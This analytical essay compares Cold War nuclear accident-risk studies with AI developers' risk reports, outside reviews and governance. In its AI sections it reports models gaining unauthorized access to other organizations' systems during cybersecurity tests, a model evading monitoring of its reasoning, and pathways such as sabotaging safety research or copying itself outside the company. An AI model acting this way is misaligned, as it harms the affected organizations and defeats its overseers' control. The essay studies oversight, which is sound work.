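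In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested two theories of dangerous technology against the nuclear record. One is that an organization can prevent serious accidents with enough training, backup systems and commitment to safety. The other is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complicated systems with tightly linked parts will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found more support for Perrow. He also argued that organizations learn poorly from near misses because people want to protect themselves and their units from blame. The reaction to "goofproofers" fits his account, as does the Defense Department's decision not to count the four bombs found armed in 1962 as an accident. But fear of blame does not explain why the Air Force created a group in 1957 to find fault with its own weapon systems.

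In his book, Schlosser stresses the distance between the engineers who studied safety and the officers who handled the weapons. Wellerstein (2014), reviewing the book in *Accidents and the bomb*, considers this the best explanation for why official accounts of accidents conflict. Air Force leaders thought the weapons were safe and dismissed other views as civilian nonsense. After a while, the Air Force no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident, so even people with clearances were misinformed.

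Wellerstein connects this with sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who build a technology know its weak points and are moderately uncertain about it. Committed users see only the finished results, so they are the most confident. Outsiders are the least confident. The Air Force's leaders fit the second group, but the study group at Kirtland does not. Its members came from the commands that used the weapons, yet they kept finding problems. They had spent weeks questioning designers, which probably mattered more than their military background. Cotter, by contrast, knew the weapons as a builder but still resisted Sandia's warning once he was responsible for the stockpile.

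### What the clean record can show

The services could answer that their procedures worked, because no American nuclear weapon had exploded by accident. This argument is stronger than some critics allow. At Goldsboro, the switch that prevented an explosion was set to safe because the crew had left it there, as the airborne alert rules required. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that an accidental explosion or launch requires several failures, and that most past incidents involved only one or two.

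Sealed-pit weapons had been in service for about 33 years without an accidental nuclear explosion when Cheney issued his ban. That record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, an average rate above about one explosion every 11 years, but it does not show that the risk was low enough for weapons that could destroy a city. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy concluded "We are living on borrowed time" after going through the classified accident reports in the 1970s.

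The record is even less useful for judging which measures helped, because there had been no accidental nuclear explosion before the reforms either. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year and the new measures cut it to 0.1 per cent, about 330 years would have to pass without an explosion before that record was twenty times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

Individual accidents are better evidence about devices, because engineers can recover a switch and check whether it worked. Similar evidence about the two-person rule would be a count of the mistakes and violations that the second person stopped. If Sagan is right about blame, though, units had a reason to leave such cases out of their reports.

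## Whether comparable in-house risk analysis of AI exists

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems face a question like the one RAND took up in 1958: how likely is a catastrophe that has never happened? In their case it would follow from a *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Some of these companies publish long analyses of the risk, and governments test the systems too. The nuclear cases suggest five tests for judging such work:

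1. The analysts work for, or inside, the body that runs the system. The Air Force accepted sensing devices because its own study group endorsed them.
2. They see its secret details. Goldstein and Miller, working from newspapers, knew of only a small part of the weapons failures in the services' files.
3. They estimate how likely a disaster is, as well as what the system could do. Knowing a bomb's yield does not help anyone judge how often one will go off.
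4. They cover deliberate acts by insiders as well as accidents. Fletcher's committee found that one technician could have fired fifty missiles, which no test of faulty parts would have revealed.
5. Someone with the power to compel change has to answer them. The services resisted Iklé's coded lock until Kennedy ordered it.

None of the main nuclear studies clearly passes all five.

| Study | Worked for the operator | Saw secret details | Estimated likelihood | Covered insiders | Somebody had to answer |
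|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Set limits and compared them with Sandia's estimates | Within the overall limit, without an estimate | No |
| Air Force safety study group, from 1957 | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes, once Air Force headquarters approved |
| RAND, 1958 | Yes, as a contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fletcher's committee, 1961 | Yes, by appointment | Yes | For a few faults | Yes | Largely |

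The fair comparison is therefore with the nuclear work as a whole, and an omission from one document does not mean that an AI company fails that comparison.

### What Anthropic estimates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the closest counterpart to the nuclear studies, beginning in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

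The following February, Anthropic wrote a similar report, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports because it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, Anthropic (2026) writes that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Also in February, a new version of the policy introduced regular Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's models, and the company issued the first of them.

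Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. They included Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable system that the company kept for internal use. The report covers three dangers: misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend; the automation of AI research; and help with chemical and biological weapons.

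*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, follows Anthropic's misalignment argument step by step. Anthropic starts with eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm. The model might do poor work on safety research, actively sabotage that research, or hide something in code or training data to help a later model. It might also copy itself to computers outside the company, keep running inside the company without permission, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

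Anthropic then divides the expected harm by kind of misalignment. Some misalignment arises by itself in training, and a person or another model could introduce some on purpose. Misalignment that arises by itself may be known or unknown, and unknown misalignment may be *pervasive*, appearing across a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is the product of three factors, which are roughly whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do, and whether the company would fail to stop it. The table gives the ratings from Anthropic's main claims.

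| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk "low" | No separate rating |

This is a real attempt to estimate likelihood, and it has the same structure as the formula for the chance of an unauthorized detonation. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but these ratings are words, which can't be multiplied into a definite probability. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance that a pervasive misalignment exists and safeguards fail to limit the harm is 1 in 50. If the same words mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 per cent, which is also a reasonable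 reading, the chance is 1 in 5,000.

Anthropic itself once confused two of these ratings. On 25 June 2026, it corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks later, the company raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

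A rough numerical range for the risk of AI misalignment would be more useful than an adjective, because outsiders can correct it. Hellman and Duda could check the 1957 limits half a century later only because the analyst had written them down as numbers. There is still a good argument for using words, since a figure for AI misalignment would rest on even less testing than the designers' tiny probabilities for Minuteman, which Fletcher's committee distrusted.

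### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Most of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. If this claim is right, looking for misalignment and not finding it is reassuring.

An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring if the search was good. Suppose the company gives a model a 1 in 20 chance of hidden misalignment before auditing it. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance.

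| Chance that the audit would expose hidden misalignment | Chance remaining after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

A weak audit barely changes the estimate. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognize tests more often than it thinks. Several of the later claims depend on the first, so an error in the first would weaken them all, much as the breakup of one aircraft at Goldsboro operated several safety devices at once.

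Anthropic has far more data than any nuclear analyst had. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It had missed a batch, and found the fourth incident while gathering records for an outside reviewer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

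Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The second figure is more informative because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, which makes them comparable to days when a bomb sits untouched in a bunker. Neither figure is a reliable rate, since all four incidents resulted from a single partner's error.

The search also relied on one of Anthropic's models to judge the behaviour of others. If Claude tends to miss a certain kind of misconduct, searching more transcripts would not reveal it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, in papers filed in October before selling shares to the public, acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

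### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's most detailed risk document of 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, covers an incident that had already happened. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

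The full account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in those weeks. OpenAI also argues that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

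A post-mortem can improve an estimate of the next accident but doesn't provide one. OpenAI's main tool for looking ahead is a set of capability thresholds. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's system card from November 2026, which rates both new models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra also "High" for the ability to improve AI itself. Like the yield of a bomb, these ratings describe how much a model could do, not how likely it is to do it without permission. OpenAI also reports that in some tests Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor had. This is evidence about likelihood, because such evasion lowers the chance that an audit would expose a problem.

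In September 2026 OpenAI proposed going further by using safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can include a probability but does not have to. Sandia's 1958 argument that a missile warhead needed no arm/safe switch was an informal safety case, and it took Air Force officers to find the gap in it. The value of a safety case therefore depends on review by someone who is free to reject it.

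Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's thresholds than to Anthropic's argument. It defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions a model should have at each level. Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR studied AI agents in use in February and March 2026. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized deployments of themselves, but not to make these hard to stop. This is a tentative judgement about likelihood, but it covers four companies and was made by an outsider. METR did not assess subtler ways AI might undermine human control.

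### Who checked the work

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports from the 2025 pilot onwards. For the Opus 4.6 report, it read the unredacted text and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026). Its access and freedom to publish varied considerably afterwards, as did the terms at OpenAI, where it worked with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The details of the four reviews below are from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026); The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*; Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026); and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

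| Subject and date of publication | What the reviewers examined | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | The models' behaviour during the incident | OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, October | Internal code, documents and some staff, with one researcher from each group | OpenAI received 61 pages, the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had cut |
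| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could say that it had |

The limit of 7 to 13 July matters because the behaviour began in May. METR and Redwood could study the incident closely, but their remit excluded the weeks when OpenAI missed the warning signs. OpenAI's account of those weeks is frank, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped it check what the models had done in its network and elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026). But outside review is most needed for a company's account of the warnings it missed.

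METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research before the August report. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position on misalignment as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

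This disagreement is unusually open by the standards of the 1950s. The Air Force study group allowed minority reports, but the public never saw them. The METR reviewers, however, had less authority than the Air Force officers, whose recommendations were binding once approved.

People inside the AI companies have the best access but the least protection. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, resigned in October 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the deeper problem is culture. One resignation can't show what a whole company is like, but Tom Brumleve's complaint at Sandia in the 1960s was enough to prompt a management review of nuclear safety.

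### The insider

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* excluded threats in which a person's deliberate wish to do harm plays a central role, but the August 2026 report includes them. The later report claims that the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment is low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the reasons are that it would be hard to plant a capable hidden flaw in a model without the company noticing, and that few people would want to, because it would not serve their interests.

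Engineers can test the first of these. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models and found their behaviour easy to spot, though it became less confident in its conclusions from this work after the Hugging Face incident. The second repeats an assumption that RAND's psychiatrist had good reason to reject. A man with a fixed delusion does not weigh his interests as his employer would, and neither does someone who believes he is preventing a greater evil. A foreign government's agent may be acting rationally on that government's behalf.

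Some of Anthropic's precautions resemble the nuclear ones. In October 2024 the company described plans for a form of the two-person rule, requiring more than one person to authorize access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also planned a programme to detect insider threats. These plans were not binding, and in May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders. The change may have good practical reasons, since expert employees are very hard to defend against, but it leaves security more dependent on their motives.

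AI risk analysis also has to treat the system itself as a possible insider, because an AI, unlike a bomb, might decide to bypass its own safeguards. The eight pathways in Anthropic's report describe what a disloyal employee with wide access might do, with the AI in the employee's place. In this respect the AI analyses cover insiders more thoroughly than the nuclear ones did, because the study of accidents and the study of deliberate acts now partly overlap.

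### Who has to answer

Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It can also approve the company's choice of reviewers. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on how these reviewers are chosen, what they can access and what their reviews contain. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review when the August report appeared, although METR later reviewed two of the report's sections.

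The power to request a review is weaker than the power to act on its findings. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the 2026 policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risk. On his account, the company is free to pause but no longer obliged to. The Air Force was always free to take the Mark 39 bomb off alert until its safety modification was complete, but it did so only after two of the bombs had fallen on North Carolina.

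Companies can still move quickly when they want to. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some evaluations and some riskier training environments. In the 1950s, by contrast, nobody grounded SAC's bombers in response to an analyst's concerns. But both companies acted after an incident, so these pauses are weak evidence that analysis alone would have been enough.

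Some outside pressure now has legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risk under California law and the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Which internal models it covers is important because an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

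### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers and belongs to the British government, so companies do not control its conclusions. But it does not run the systems it studies, and it depends on developers for access to their secrets. On 4 August 2026 it also reported an accident in one of its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

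Anthropic had not reviewed the records of that test when it published its August Risk Report. Sandia's engineers had a similar difficulty with military accident reports before 1958. Anthropic's delay may have been only a few weeks, but the incident bore directly on the rating it was about to publish.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models in cooperation with developers. Such tests mainly measure what a model can do, and they do not by themselves give a government the power to make a company change the model.

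RAND has also returned to the subject, publishing work on how governments could prepare for a loss of control of AI. In 1958 it worked for the Air Force and could read classified files. Private companies now own the most advanced AI systems, so a RAND analyst writing for the public is probably in a position closer to Goldstein and Miller's than to Iklé's.

The Pentagon might come closer to the old arrangement. The defence authorization act for 2026 requires it to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to look ahead at advanced AI, with a report due to Congress at the end of January 2027. Such a committee works inside an organization that uses AI for military purposes, can see classified material, and answers to people with authority over budgets. It could therefore pass more of the five tests than the government's civilian testers can. But its brief also covers how to adopt AI, and being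 asked to speed up adoption gives it a reason to play down the dangers.

The Defense Department has strong powers over AI companies. It has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute involving mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the company's share filing as described in TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. That dispute was about what the military may do with AI, not whether the military can keep control of it.

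On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor and the board committee might together give a safety case the reader and the authority it needs. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law. After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to Mowshowitz's account of Calvin's criticisms. This resembles General Power's objection in 1957 to restrictions on his bombers.

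Congress, which played a decisive part in the history of the coded lock, has also taken an interest in AI. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further incidents. Painter, METR's president, spoke to a Senate subcommittee the day after the companies signed the accord. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more authority and access in 1960, since it supervised the nuclear programme by law and could take a weapons scientist into the bases. Even OpenAI wanted more compulsion, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements.

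### What outsiders cannot see

In 1958 the public had official assurance that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was negligible, while RAND's memorandum and the 1957 study of acceptable limits were secret. Goldstein and Miller were relying on public information when they concluded, wrongly on the technical side, that there were no experts on accidental war.

The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Public documents refer to company analysis that outsiders cannot read, including a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and 61 pages that METR and Redwood wrote for OpenAI. Either could contain numerical estimates that the public versions lack. A classified government estimate might leave no public trace, and the Army's missing 1955 study left almost none.

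Secrecy can explain why no military or intelligence study is public, but it is not evidence that one exists. The nuclear record gives some reason to expect one, since the military services commissioned several studies once they had thousands of weapons. It also gives reason for doubt, because the services owned those weapons and could order Sandia to explain a circuit, whereas an intelligence agency may have to ask a company how it trains its models.

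### Better evidence and weaker authority

The strongest arguments that today's work already exceeds the studies of the 1950s concern evidence and openness. RAND had to reason from a few dozen accidents and no accidental nuclear explosions. Anthropic can search hundreds of millions of records, and it can deliberately create the fault it fears to see whether its checks find it. It publishes its argument with a list of weaknesses, and outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with it within months, whereas Hellman had to wait about fifty years to do the same with the earlier studies.

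Selling shares may also encourage a company to disclose its risks, because it can face legal action if it misleads investors about them. Anthropic therefore had a reason, which no SAC commander had, to admit the gaps in its monitoring. But lawyers advise companies to list every conceivable danger in filings for investors, which makes any single admission less informative.

The first objection to the comparison is that Anthropic's analysis is not independent. The AEC argued that people cannot both promote a weapon and judge it, and the same applies to Anthropic, which writes the Risk Report, sets the thresholds in it and profits from the models it covers. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion. The day before the sale, a statement led by the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, criticized the company's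 risk-taking, and it has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Sandia also reviewed its own designs and wanted to keep its place as a supplier, but the armed services, the AEC and Congress could each overrule it. METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic, which may embarrass the company but does not oblige it to act.

The objection about authority seems more serious because it also affects timing. The Defense Department's 1960 directive required a study of each weapon system before it entered service. Anthropic reviews its models before using them internally, but METR gave its outside verdict on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the date the Risk Report describes, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.
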